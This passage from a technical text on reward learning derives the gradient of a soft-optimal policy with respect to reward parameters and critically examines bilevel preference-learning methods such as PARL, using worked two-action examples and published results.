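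These derivatives form the matrix $\nabla_v F_x$. Each of its rows sums to $\gamma < 1$, so $I - \nabla_v F_x$ is invertible, as the implicit function theorem requires. Therefore, $V^*$ is differentiable in $x$ wherever the reward is continuously differentiable. The argument does not require the return to be convex.

The two-action example ends after one action, so it has no future values to contract. Suppose instead that the agent faces the same choice over and over, with $\gamma = 0.9$. At $x = 1$ and $\tau = 1$ the map becomes $F(v) = 0.9v + 1.313$. Applying it repeatedly from 0 gives 1.313, 2.495, 3.559 and so on, and each step removes a tenth of the remaining distance to the fixed point, 13.13.

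### Differentiating the value

The derivative of $\tau \log \sum_a \exp(Q(s,a)/\tau)$ is an average of the derivatives of the $Q(s,a)$, with weights proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\tau)$. The factors of $\tau$ cancel. At the fixed point these weights are the probabilities $\pi^*(a \mid s)$, so differentiating both sides of the soft Bellman equation gives

$$\nabla_x V^*(s) = \sum_a \pi^*(a \mid s) \Big[\, \nabla_x r_x(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \nabla_x V^*(s') \,\Big].$$

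This has the form of an ordinary value equation. It is the equation for the value of a fixed policy $\pi^*$, without any entropy bonus, in an environment that pays $\nabla_x r_x(s,a)$ in place of the reward. If $x$ has many components, there is one such equation for each. Substituting the equation into itself over and over, as in the proof of the policy gradient theorem, yields

$$\nabla_x V^*(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \nabla_x r_x(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big].$$

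The formula for $\nabla_x Q^*(s,a)$ is the same except that the first action is $a$. So the derivative of the optimal value is the expected discounted sum of reward gradients as the agent follows the optimal policy. One can estimate it by running the policy and adding up the discounted values of $\nabla_x r_x$, without knowing the transition probabilities. Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, use the recursive form instead. They learn the two functions with a method like Q-learning, a standard way of estimating action values, but with the reward gradient in place of the reward.

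In the repeated two-action example, the reward gradient is 1 for a and 0 for b. The agent picks a with probability 0.731, so the formula gives $0.731/(1-0.9) = 7.31$. Differentiating the fixed point $V^* = \log(1+e^x)/(1-\gamma)$ directly at $x = 1$ gives the same value.

### The score of the trained policy

The soft-optimal policy satisfies $\log \pi^*(a \mid s) = (Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s))/\tau$. Differentiating gives the central result:

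$$\nabla_x \log \pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{\nabla_x Q^*(s,a) - \nabla_x V^*(s)}{\tau} = \frac{A^{\nabla r}(s,a)}{\tau}.$$

Here $A^{\nabla r}$ is an advantage computed with the reward's gradient in place of the reward. It measures how much more discounted reward gradient the agent collects by taking action $a$ now and then following its policy than by following its policy throughout. Raising a component of $x$ makes an action more probable if that component of the action's $A^{\nabla r}$ is positive. The left-hand side is a score function, taken with respect to the reward parameters $x$ instead of the policy parameters $\theta$ used earlier.

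In the repeated example, $\nabla_x Q^*$ is $1 + 0.9 \times 7.31 = 7.58$ for a and 6.58 for b. Subtracting 7.31 leaves advantages of $+0.269$ and $-0.731$. These equal the single-choice values $1-p$ and $-p$, because both actions lead to the same future and its contribution cancels. For the same reason, a parameter that adds the same amount to every reward in a task that never ends changes $V^*$ greatly but does not affect the policy.

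Future rewards matter when the actions lead to different states. Suppose that both actions give zero immediate reward, b ends the run, and a leads to a second state whose only action gives reward $x$. In the first state, the agent picks a with probability $\sigma(\gamma x/\tau)$, which depends on $x$ even though the gradient of the immediate reward is zero for both actions. The formula accounts for this dependence because it includes the later reward, which makes $\nabla_x Q^*(\text{a})$ equal to $\gamma$.

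Yang and colleagues also bound how strongly the optimal policy responds to changes in the reward. If no reward gradient is longer than $C$, then the gradient of $\log \pi^*(a \mid s)$ has length at most $2C/(\tau(1-\gamma))$. With $C = 1$, $\tau = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is 20. It grows to 2,000 at $\tau = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, so an agent with a low temperature and a long horizon can be very sensitive to its reward. In the repeated two-action example, though, the gradient is never longer than $1/\tau$, whatever the discount factor.

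### A policy gradient for reward parameters

Suppose that whoever sets the reward judges the trained agent by an outer utility $u(s,a)$, which doesn't depend on $x$. In reward shaping, one of the applications that Yang and colleagues describe, $u$ is the reward of the original task, which may be too sparse to learn from, and $r_x$ is an auxiliary reward meant to make training easier. The designer wants to raise

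$$U(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t u(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The utility depends on $x$ only through the policy, so the policy gradient theorem applies with $x$ in place of $\theta$ and $u$ in place of the reward. Let $A^u$ be the advantage under $u$. Inserting the score from the last subsection gives

$$\nabla_x U(x) = \frac{1}{\tau}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t A^u(s_t,a_t)\, A^{\nabla r}(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

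The discount weights $\gamma^t$ sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$. Dividing by that sum turns the weighted visits into a probability distribution over states, $\bar d(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s)$, and the formula becomes

$$\nabla_x U(x) = \frac{1}{\tau(1-\gamma)}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \bar d,\; a \sim \pi^*}\big[\, A^u(s,a)\, A^{\nabla r}(s,a) \,\big].$$

Both advantages average to zero in every state, so the expected product is a covariance, averaged over the states that the agent visits. A parameter has a positive gradient if the actions it encourages tend to have high $A^u$. If a parameter rewards a cleaning robot for moving fast, and fast movements knock things over, then $A^{\nabla r}$ is high for actions with low $A^u$ and the gradient is negative. States where the agent is almost certain of its choice contribute little, because its actions there hardly vary.

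For the single-choice example, let $u(\text{a}) = 1$ and $u(\text{b}) = 0$. Both advantages are then $1-p$ for a and $-p$ for b, and the expected product is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

If the agent acts only once, there is no discounting factor, so the gradient is $p(1-p)/\tau$, which equals 0.25 at $x = 0$ and $\tau = 1$. This matches the derivative of $U = \sigma(x/\tau)$, the probability of picking action $a$. If the agent repeats the choice forever with $\gamma = 0.9$, the gradient is multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$.

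Yang and colleagues state their version for an outer objective $\phi(x)$ that averages some function $\ell$ of whole trajectories, which may itself contain $x$. For a single trajectory it reads

$$\nabla_x \phi(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\nabla_x \ell(\zeta; x)\big] + \frac{1}{\tau}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\ell(\zeta; x) \sum_t A^{\nabla r}(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The first part is the direct term and the second is the policy-response term. Their sum is the hypergradient, the full gradient of the outer objective. If $\ell$ is the discounted utility of a run, the direct term vanishes and the policy-response term is REINFORCE with the trained policy's score. Dropping the utility that came before each action and subtracting a baseline then gives the product of advantages.

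Their own way of fitting reward shaping into this formula is less convenient. They treat the trajectory as one step long and, because they minimise, set $\ell$ to the negative of the original task's action value at the first step. But that action value depends on $x$ through every later decision, so the term that looks like the direct effect of $x$ also includes the policy's response from the second step on. The policy gradient theorem makes all of these responses explicit.

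The original task may also differ from the training environment in its transition probabilities, as when an engineer trains a robot in simulation and evaluates it in a real kitchen. The visited states and $A^u$ then come from the kitchen, but $A^{\nabla r}$ still comes from the simulator, because the policy is trained on the reward there.

### Value under the learned reward

The formula for $\nabla_x V^*$ contains no derivative of the policy, even though the policy changes with $x$, because $\pi^*$ already maximises the value. At a maximum, a small change in the policy has no first-order effect on the value, so only the change in the rewards contributes to the gradient. Economists call this the envelope theorem.

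The product of advantages gives the same answer. Suppose the outer utility is the learned reward plus the entropy bonus, so that the utility of an action is $r_x(s,a) - \tau \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$. The advantage of an action is then $Q^*(s,a) - \tau \log \pi^*(a \mid s) - V^*(s)$, which is zero for every action by the definition of the soft-optimal policy. Less probable actions have lower action values, but their larger entropy bonus exactly makes up the difference. Because one advantage in the product is always zero, the policy-response term disappears, leaving only the direct term.

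In the single-choice example at $x = 1$ and $\tau = 1$, the derivative of $V^*$ is 0.731, the probability of picking a. Raising $x$ to 1.1 increases $V^*$ by 0.0741, of which retraining contributes 0.0010. Raising $x$ from 1 to 2 increases $V^*$ by 0.814, of which retraining contributes 0.083. For small changes in $x$, the contribution from retraining grows with the square of the change, so it doesn't appear in the first derivative.

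The derivative of the expected reward alone includes a policy-response term, because the agent maximises expected reward plus an entropy bonus. The derivative is $p + x\,p(1-p)/\tau$, or $0.731 + 0.197$ at the same point, and the second term is the policy response. As $x$ rises, the agent gives up entropy to collect more reward, and at this point the entropy bonus falls at the same rate, 0.197. A response term therefore appears even when the utility differs from the training objective only by leaving out the entropy bonus, and it will usually appear when the utility is unrelated to the learned reward.

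With the utility $u(\text{a}) = 1$, $u(\text{b}) = 0$, the gradient of $U$ is $p(1-p)/\tau$, which is positive everywhere. Gradient ascent therefore increases $x$ without limit, because a larger $x$ makes the agent pick a more reliably. It doesn't stop at $x = 1$, even though the example's reward equals the utility there. If $U$ includes an entropy bonus at the agent's own temperature, the gradient becomes $p(1-p)(1-x)/\tau$, which is zero at $x = 1$. Yang and colleagues allow the outer task to have its own temperature. In general, the outer problem selects a reward that produces good behaviour, which needn't be the reward that describes what the designer values.

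### Temperature and the jump at a tie

Everything so far has relied on a positive temperature. The gradient $p(1-p)/\tau$ in the single-choice example shows what the temperature does:

| Temperature $\tau$ | Gradient at $x = 0$ | Gradient at $x = 0.1$ | Gradient at $x = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.249 | 0.197 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 1.97 | 0.0005 |
| 0.01 | 25 | 0.0045 | less than $10^{-41}$ |

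At a high temperature, the policy responds weakly to the reward but almost equally at every $x$ in the table. Lowering the temperature strengthens the response near the tie at $x = 0$ and removes it elsewhere. The area under the gradient is 1 at every temperature, because the probability of a rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from very negative to very positive. About 90% of that rise takes place between $-3\tau$ and $3\tau$, or between $-0.03$ and $0.03$ when $\tau = 0.01$.

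As the temperature goes to zero, the whole rise happens at the tie, which gives the all-or-nothing policy again. The derivative of this policy is zero on both sides of the tie. But the optimal value remains continuous. It is the larger of $x$ and 0, so its slope changes from 0 to 1 at the tie.

Larger problems have the same jumps. Without entropy, if one action is strictly best in each state, it stays best under a small enough change in the reward, because the action values change continuously with $x$. The optimal policy therefore stays the same and its derivative is zero, so the gradient doesn't tell a designer which way to move $x$, however badly the agent is doing. When a larger change makes another action better in some state, the policy jumps.

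Low temperatures cause much the same problem in practice. If the example starts at $x = -1$, where the agent favours the wrong action, gradient ascent on $U$ with a step size of 1 takes five steps to make the agent favour a at $\tau = 1$, but more than 200 at $\tau = 0.1$. At the lower temperature, the step size is also too large near the tie, where the gradient is 2.5. Raising the temperature improves the gradient but makes the trained agent more random, which may reduce the designer's utility by more than the better gradient increases it. In slides for a 2025 talk, Yang and colleagues list settings without regularisation (here, without the entropy bonus) as future work.

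When the policy is a neural network, entropy still makes the soft-optimal table of probabilities unique, but many settings of the network's weights can be equally good. A network with limited capacity may also be unable to represent the table, in which case the formula holds only approximately. Saxena and colleagues assume that the solution training reaches is isolated from the others and changes smoothly with small changes in $x$. They warn that without such an assumption, the agent's response may jump from one solution to another, and the outer objective has no meaningful gradient.

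### Estimating the gradient from runs

Yang and colleagues turn the formula into an algorithm with nested loops. The inner loop trains the agent on the current reward until its policy is close to soft-optimal, starting from the previous round's policy to save time. The outer loop then samples runs of that policy in the outer task. At each state and action in these runs, it estimates $A^{\nabla r}$ by simulating further runs and adding up the discounted reward gradients. It combines these estimates into an estimate of the hypergradient and takes one step in $x$.

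For the sampled version, Yang and colleagues assume a simulator that can start a run from any chosen state and action. Computer games and physics engines can often do this, but a physical robot can't. The side runs also have to stop after some number of steps $T$, which omits at most a fraction $\gamma^T$ of the largest possible discounted sum. For $\gamma = 0.9$ and $T = 50$, that fraction is about 0.5%.

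Even a large reward network doesn't require storing $A^{\nabla r}$ for every parameter. An engineer can multiply the reward total of each side run by the matching value of $A^u$, sum the products and differentiate the sum once with respect to $x$, holding the runs and the $A^u$ values fixed. If the transition probabilities are known, the side runs are unnecessary, because $\nabla_x V^*$ can be found by solving a system of linear equations. The model-based algorithm by Yang and colleagues solves that system gradually, taking one improvement step per outer round.

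The average squared length of the hypergradient over $K$ rounds provably shrinks in proportion to $1/K$, down to a floor set by how accurately the inner loop trains the policy. Sampling noise greatly increases the computation needed. The stochastic version needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-3.5}$ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, to bring the average squared length below $\epsilon$. Making $\epsilon$ ten times smaller therefore takes roughly 3,000 times as many samples.

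A small hypergradient is weak evidence that the reward is good. In the single-choice example at $\tau = 0.1$ and $x = -1$, the gradient is below 0.0005, yet the agent picks the wrong action more than 99.99% of the time. By the convergence theorem's standard, this is close to success. The theorem is still useful for ruling out training that never settles, but a designer also has to check the utility.

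### Learning from demonstrations

The score of the trained policy also gives a way to learn a reward from recordings of an expert. The idea is to choose the $x$ under which a soft-optimal agent would have been most likely to take the expert's actions. With discounting, the objective is

$$L_E(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

The recordings are fixed, and $x$ enters only through $\pi^*$, so the whole gradient comes from the policy's response to the reward. Inserting the score gives an expected sum of $\gamma^t\,(\nabla_x Q^*(s_t,a_t) - \nabla_x V^*(s_t))/\tau$ along the expert's trajectories. Each $\nabla_x Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ equals $\nabla_x r_x(s_t,a_t)$ plus $\gamma$ times the expected $\nabla_x V^*(s_{t+1})$. That second part cancels against the $-\nabla_x V^*$ of the next step. After all the cancellations only the reward gradients and the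 first value term, $-\nabla_x V^*(s_0)$, remain. And $\nabla_x V^*(s_0)$ is the discounted reward gradient that the agent expects to collect from the same starting state. So

$$\nabla_x L_E(x) = \frac{1}{\tau}\left( \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \nabla_x r_x(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \nabla_x r_x(s_t,a_t)\Big] \right).$$

The update raises the reward for the expert's behaviour and lowers it for the agent's. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the gradient is the expert's expected feature totals minus the agent's, so it is zero when the two match. An older method, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, imposes this match as a constraint from the start.

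Suppose an expert in the single-choice example picks $a$ 90% of the time. With $\tau = 1$, the gradient is $0.9 - 0.731 = 0.169$ at $x = 1$ and reaches zero at $x = \log 9 \approx 2.20$. With $\tau = 0.1$, it reaches zero at $x \approx 0.22$. The demonstrations determine only the ratio $x/\tau$, so an engineer who assumes the wrong temperature for the expert gets the wrong scale for the reward. Comparison data don't depend on this assumption because the Bradley–Terry model contains no agent temperature.

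*Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) uses this gradient for language models. The agent has the usual penalty for drifting from a reference policy, with weight $\beta$, instead of an entropy bonus. The reference policy doesn't depend on $x$, so the same derivation works with $\beta$ in place of $\tau$. The paper's printed formula omits the resulting factor $1/\beta$. With demonstrations alone, this only rescales the step size. But the paper adds this gradient to that of the comparison loss, so the omission changes the balance between the two kinds of data. At $\beta = 0.1$, the demonstration gradient is a tenth of the size that the stated objective implies.

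In each round, Li and colleagues' algorithm improves the policy for the current reward and samples a response from it. The algorithm then takes a gradient step on the reward, using both a comparison of that response with an expert's and a pair of ranked responses. Each step only approximates the exact gradient because the policy is only partly trained when it is sampled. Li and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the policy's average distance from the optimal one and the average squared gradient both shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ rounds.

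On a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, the joint method eventually scored higher than the usual approach of training the reward first and then the policy, for language models with 160 million, 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. Another reward model, not people, gave the scores. The joint method both fits its reward to demonstrations as well as rankings and keeps updating that reward while the policy trains, so the comparison supports the combination but doesn't measure how much of the gain comes from the policy-response gradient.

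## Preference losses that count the policy's response

Unlike an expert's recordings, comparisons between the agent's own runs depend on the reward parameters, because a different reward trains a different agent, and people then compare different runs. In *PARL*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2024) include this dependence in the objective. They call the objective of the usual alternating procedure incorrect because it fits the reward to each batch of comparisons as if the reward had not influenced the batch. They think this omission helps explain why agents trained from preferences do worse than agents trained on the true reward.

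### The bilevel objective

The inner problem in PARL is to train the agent on $r_x$ until it follows the best policy for that reward, $\pi^*$. The outer problem is to choose $x$. For a given $x$, two runs of $\pi^*$ are drawn independently, a person says which is better, and the loss measures how badly $r_x$ predicted the answer:

$$\bar L(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\zeta_1, \zeta_2 \sim \pi^*,\ \mu}\big[\,\ell_x\,\big], \qquad \ell_x = -\mu \log P_x - (1-\mu)\log(1-P_x).$$

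The label $\mu$ and the Bradley–Terry probability $P_x$ are defined as before, and $\ell_x$ is the usual cross-entropy for one pair. But $x$ now appears both in the prediction $P_x$ and, through $\pi^*$, in the distribution of the runs.

Chakraborty and colleagues maximise a likelihood, which is equivalent to minimising the loss. Their printed algorithm subtracts the likelihood's gradient, so anyone implementing it has to reverse the sign. They also allow an extra term $Z(x)$, a penalty or prior on the reward parameters. Their inner problem has no entropy bonus, and they assume that it has a unique best setting of the policy parameters. Without the bonus, the two-action example has no finite best $\theta$, so the calculations here use the soft-optimal policy, as Yang and colleagues do in their version of the problem.

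### The two parts of the hypergradient

Let $h(\mu \mid \zeta_1, \zeta_2)$ be the probability that the person gives answer $\mu$ to a pair. A labelled pair occurs with probability $p(\zeta_1)\,p(\zeta_2)\,h(\mu \mid \zeta_1, \zeta_2)$, where $p$ is the distribution of runs under $\pi^*$. $h$ does not depend on $x$, since a person shown the same pair answers the same way whatever reward trained the agent.

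The expected loss is the sum of $\ell_x$ times this probability over all labelled pairs. The product rule gives one sum with the gradient of $\ell_x$ and another with the gradient of the probability. The log-derivative step turns the second sum back into an average, and the logarithm separates the two runs:

$$\nabla_x \bar L = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(P_x - \mu)\,(\nabla_x R_x(\zeta_1) - \nabla_x R_x(\zeta_2))\big]}_{\text{direct term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\,\ell_x\,(\nabla_x \log p(\zeta_1) + \nabla_x \log p(\zeta_2))\,\big]}_{\text{policy-response term}}.$$

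The direct term is the ordinary gradient of the comparison loss, averaged over the current policy's runs. In the other term, $\nabla_x \log p(\zeta)$ is the sum of $\nabla_x \log \pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)$ over the steps of the run. Each summand is the advantage computed with the reward gradient in place of the reward, divided by $\tau$.

Estimating the direct term requires labelled pairs and a differentiable reward. Pairs from older policies are usually good enough, because under the Bradley–Terry model they affect how quickly the fit converges but not the reward it converges to. The policy-response term requires labelled pairs from the current policy, or weights that correct for the mismatch between policies. It also requires the score of the trained policy, which takes either extra simulated runs, as in Yang and colleagues' method, or second derivatives, as in PARL.

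The label affects the policy-response term only through the size of the loss. Suppose the reward model gives a 90% probability that the person will prefer $\zeta_1$. If the person does, the loss is 0.105. If the person prefers $\zeta_2$, the loss is 2.303, about 22 times as large. In either case the loss multiplies the scores of both runs, and gradient descent moves $x$ to make both runs less probable, including the preferred one. Training a policy on the learned reward, by contrast, makes high-reward runs more probable.

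Subtracting a constant from the loss doesn't change the expected gradient, for the same reason that a baseline doesn't change the expected policy gradient. A typical loss would be a sensible constant, since the update then makes a pair's two runs less probable only if the pair's loss is above average. The preference loss depends on the totals of both runs and doesn't split into steps, so it doesn't allow the other noise reduction from the policy gradient theorem, which is to multiply each action's score by only the rewards that come after it. If each run has 50 steps, all 100 scores have the same multiplier, which depends on one label.

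### A true gap of 4

The formula is the correct gradient of PARL's objective, but this does not guarantee that the objective has its minimum at the right reward. Arithmetic on the two-action example can settle whether it does.

Suppose people prefer a to b with log-odds of 4, so they choose a 98.2% of the time. The reward model can represent this exactly, with $x = 4$. Both runs come from the soft-optimal policy at $\tau = 1$, so each contains a with probability $p = \sigma(x)$. If both runs contain the same action, the person has no reason to prefer either and answers at random.

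A pair of identical actions has a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ whatever $x$ is. A pair of different actions has an average loss of $H(x) = \log(1+e^{-x}) + 0.018x$, where 0.018 is the share of votes for b. This is lowest at $x = 4$, where it equals 0.090. Since the actions differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, the full objective is

$$\bar L(x) = \log 2 - 2p(1-p)\,\big[\log 2 - H(x)\big].$$

| $x$ | Direct term | Policy-response term | Full gradient | Loss $\bar L(x)$ |
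|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −0.084 | +0.188 | +0.104 | 0.901 |
| 0 | −0.241 | 0 | −0.241 | 0.693 |
| 1 | −0.099 | +0.066 | −0.033 | 0.551 |
| 2 | −0.021 | +0.085 | +0.064 | 0.582 |
| 4 | 0 | +0.021 | +0.021 | 0.672 |

The loss is lowest at $x \approx 1.19$, where it is about 0.548. At the true value, the loss is 0.672 and the full gradient is positive, so gradient descent starting there moves away from the true value.

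The reason is that the loss has two parts: the misfit, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's true preferences and the predicted ones, and the unpredictability of the answers, which remains even with a perfect reward model. At $x = 4$ the misfit is zero, but the unpredictability is 0.672, because the agent picks action a so reliably that 96% of the pairs contain two identical actions, and the answers for those pairs are coin flips. At $x = 1.19$ the misfit is 0.070, but the unpredictability falls to 0.477, because more of the pairs contain a clear winner and a clear loser. An ordinary fit to a fixed dataset can't reduce the unpredictability, since the pairs are already chosen, but in PARL's objective $x$ also affects which pairs come up.

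In the table's row for $x = 1$, for example, 53% of the pairs consist of two a's. These pairs tell us nothing about what people want, and they contribute nothing to the direct term. But in the policy-response term, each pair's loss of 0.693 is multiplied by twice the score of a. Together they make the largest contribution to that term, +0.199, which pushes $x$ down. Pairs of two b's contribute −0.073 and mixed pairs −0.060, so the total is the +0.066 in the table.

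The agent also does worse at the minimum. When $x = 1.19$, it picks $a$ 76.7% of the time, compared with 98.2% when $x = 4$, so its average true reward is 3.07 instead of 3.93.

The minimum also depends on the agent's temperature, though the person's preferences don't, so the same preferences yield different learned rewards at different temperatures. At $\tau = 4$, where the policy responds only weakly to the reward, the minimum is at $x \approx 2.67$. At $\tau = 0.25$, it is at $x \approx 0.36$.

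Descent on the full objective can do much worse from a bad start. The loss has a peak of 0.992 at $x \approx -1.75$, and from any smaller $x$, descent takes $x$ towards minus infinity. The reward model there wrongly predicts that people prefer b, so each mixed pair adds a large loss. That loss can be reduced by correcting the reward or by training an agent that always picks b, so that mixed pairs never come up. To the left of the peak, descent moves towards the agent that always picks b. Small steps along the direct term alone still take $x$ to 4 from any start.

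Replacing the random answers to identical pairs does not solve the problem in general. Recording these pairs as ties, as Christiano and colleagues did, makes no difference, because a tie also has a loss of 0.693. If the engineer counts them as zero loss, the objective approaches zero as the agent becomes certain of either action, so no finite $x$ is best. Discarding them and averaging over the remaining pairs restores the minimum at $x = 4$, but only because the example has two actions, so every remaining pair compares the same two. With three or more actions, the policy would still determine the proportions of easy and hard comparisons among the remaining pairs.

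The same issue arises for an agent with a long task. Suppose a simulated robot has learned to do a nearly perfect backflip every time. People who compare two of its backflips can only guess which is better, so each pair has a loss of about 0.693. If a second robot lands half of its backflips and falls over the rest of the time, many comparisons between its attempts are easy to predict. PARL's objective can therefore be lower for the second robot.

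### Stable points and optimal points

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies the general problem of predictions that affect the data on which they are later judged. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper distinguishes two kinds of solution. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss on the data that its own use produces, with those data held fixed. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is judged on the data that model would produce.

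In the two-action example, $x = 4$ is stable and $x \approx 1.19$ is optimal. The alternating procedure refits the reward to the latest policy's comparisons and then retrains the policy, so it searches for a stable point. PARL uses its hypergradient to search for an optimal point, or at least one where the full gradient is zero.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two kinds of solution lie close together if the loss curves strongly enough compared with how fast the data change. That guarantee is of little use here because, with the policy held fixed, the curvature of the loss at $x = 4$ is only about 0.0006. The curvature is this small because the agent rarely produces a pair from which $x$ could be learned.

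The word "optimal" can mislead here. For the bank, the loss after deployment may be what matters, so a model that accounts for its own effects is better by the bank's own standard. But someone who fits a reward to comparisons mostly wants to know what people prefer, and uses the prediction loss to find out. Similarly, a teacher who sets easier questions will see better marks, but the marks will be a worse measure of what the pupils know. Preference learning does have an advantage that Perdomo and colleagues' general setting lacks. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the true parameters minimise the expected loss on any mixture of pairs, so they are always a stable point.

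### The case for counting the response

Chakraborty and colleagues start from the problem that policies can drift away from the runs on which their rewards were fitted, as the endless rallies in Pong showed. They argue that existing methods guide the agent at first but don't keep checking that it behaves as people want.

The alternating procedure also collects new comparisons, which already deals with much of the drift. The response term adds an incentive to move the policy towards runs on which the reward model predicts preferences well. This could help when a reward network is too small to be accurate everywhere. If the network judges a walking robot accurately on level ground but poorly on stairs, the response term shifts the reward so that the trained robot spends more time on level ground. In language models, the penalty for drifting from a reference policy serves a similar purpose.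 But the preference loss is high both where the reward model is wrong and where people are merely undecided, and the gradient doesn't distinguish between these cases. The response term would therefore also steer the robot away from ground on which it walks equally well every time, since people would have no clear preference between those runs.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested PARL only on simulated robots. They used a two-legged walker from the DeepMind Control Suite and two tasks from the Meta-World collection, in which a robot arm opens a door or presses a button. A program replaced the human judges. It compared runs by their true reward, with some randomness, short-sightedness and mistakes added to make its judgments more like a person's.

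They compared their algorithm, A-PARL, with two versions of the alternating procedure. PEBBLE (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) needs less feedback because it pre-trains the agent without rewards and relabels the agent's old experience whenever the reward model changes. SURF (Park and colleagues, 2022) adds altered copies of the data, as well as labels generated by the reward model itself. Averaged over five random seeds, A-PARL earned more true reward than either and came close to an agent trained on the true reward. After 500,000 steps on the door task, a robot trained with A-PARL opened the door, while one trained with PEBBLE got stuck.

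Chakraborty and colleagues report a reduction in the samples needed to solve a task, which they put at "up to 63%" in the published abstract and "approximately 63%" in the discussion of results. They don't give a figure for each task and they present the results as learning curves, so the size of the gain on a typical task is hard to state. They also limited data augmentation in the SURF baseline, which they considered fairer, and they acknowledge that more of it could improve SURF significantly.

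The larger problem is that the experiments don't isolate the policy-response term. In the published comparison, one complete system outperformed two others on three tasks, but the gain could come from other details of the implementation, or from the first-order approximations that, according to the appendix, replaced the exact hypergradient. A cleaner test would run the same code with and without the response term, on the same number of labels. The convergence theorem doesn't establish whether the term helps either. It shows that the average squared gradient of PARL's objective shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ over $T$ rounds, and in the two-action example a small gradient means that $x$ is either near 1.19 or going to minus infinity.

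### More return and worse predictions

Yang and colleagues ran a broader test, on three Atari games and three simulated robots. They compared their bilevel method, which uses both parts of the hypergradient, with the alternating method of Christiano and colleagues and with an agent trained on the true reward. Each preference method received 3,000 pairs of runs, and the results are averages of true return over five seeds:

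| Task | Bilevel method | Alternating method | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 8,460 ± 1,989 | 6,125 ± 433 | 9,780 ± 1,877 |
| Seaquest | 747 ± 16 | 562 ± 38 | 891 ± 31 |
| Space Invaders | 596 ± 24 | 484 ± 27 | 784 ± 57 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,284 ± 363 | 3,467 ± 424 | 5,770 ± 765 |
| Walker2d | 2,996 ± 97 | 2,389 ± 102 | 4,553 ± 23 |
| Hopper | 2,812 ± 218 | 2,456 ± 457 | 2,208 ± 18 |

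The bilevel method beat the alternating one on every task, by between 15% and 38%. Two other bilevel methods in the same experiments beat the alternating method in 11 of 12 comparisons. These results support the proponents better than PARL's three tasks do, because an accident of one implementation is unlikely to explain all of them. Yang and colleagues overstate their results when they describe their method as on a par with training on the true reward, since it earned only 66% as much reward on Walker2d. The BeamRider results vary a lot between seeds. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the gap between the two preference methods there is about 2.6 standard errors.

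On BeamRider, the bilevel method's agent earned more true return than the alternating method's, even though it had trained on a reward model that was much worse at predicting which run the judge would prefer. That model's accuracy was about 54%, barely above chance, compared with about 85% for the alternating method's.

Yang and colleagues explain this as a difference in exploration. They say the alternating method fits the preferences closely but doesn't search for rewards that would lead to a better policy, while the bilevel method does both, because its direct term exploits the preference data and its response term explores other rewards. Accurate predictions don't guarantee a good agent, as Tien and colleagues found when their robots failed.

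A less favourable interpretation is that the bilevel method's reward no longer estimates anyone's preferences. It may still work as a training signal for that particular agent. But with an accuracy of 54%, it is close to useless for finding out what people want, judging another agent's behaviour or checking whether the first agent is doing the right thing.

The accuracy figures may be misleading, depending on which pairs the two reward models had to predict. In the two-action example, a perfect reward model would be right on only 52% of the pairs from its own agent, because nearly all of them contain two identical actions. The distorted model with $x = 1.19$ would be right on 67% of the pairs from its own agent. If each BeamRider model was tested on its own agent's runs, the bilevel method's 54% could partly reflect a more consistent agent whose runs are hard to rank. If both were tested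 on the same varied set of pairs, the less flattering reading is much more likely to be correct.

The example doesn't explain the BeamRider result. It predicts a worse agent and more predictable comparisons, but Yang and colleagues found a better agent and less accurate predictions. Something other than the pull towards easy comparisons must have caused this, perhaps noise in the estimated response term, which would keep changing the reward and so vary the agent's experience. It would help to measure the accuracy of both reward models on a common set of pairs, and the return of new agents trained from scratch on each final reward, held fixed. If new agents trained on the bilevel method's reward also did well, the reward itself would be good. If they did badly, the original agent must have benefited from how the reward changed during training.

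### Regularisers

The term $Z(x)$ in PARL's formulation could correct the objective, but only for someone with independent knowledge of the reward. In the two-action example, the full gradient at $x = 4$ is about 0.021, so adding a term $-0.021x$ would make $x = 4$ stationary, but choosing that coefficient requires knowing the answer in advance. An ordinary penalty on large rewards would push $x$ further below 1.19.

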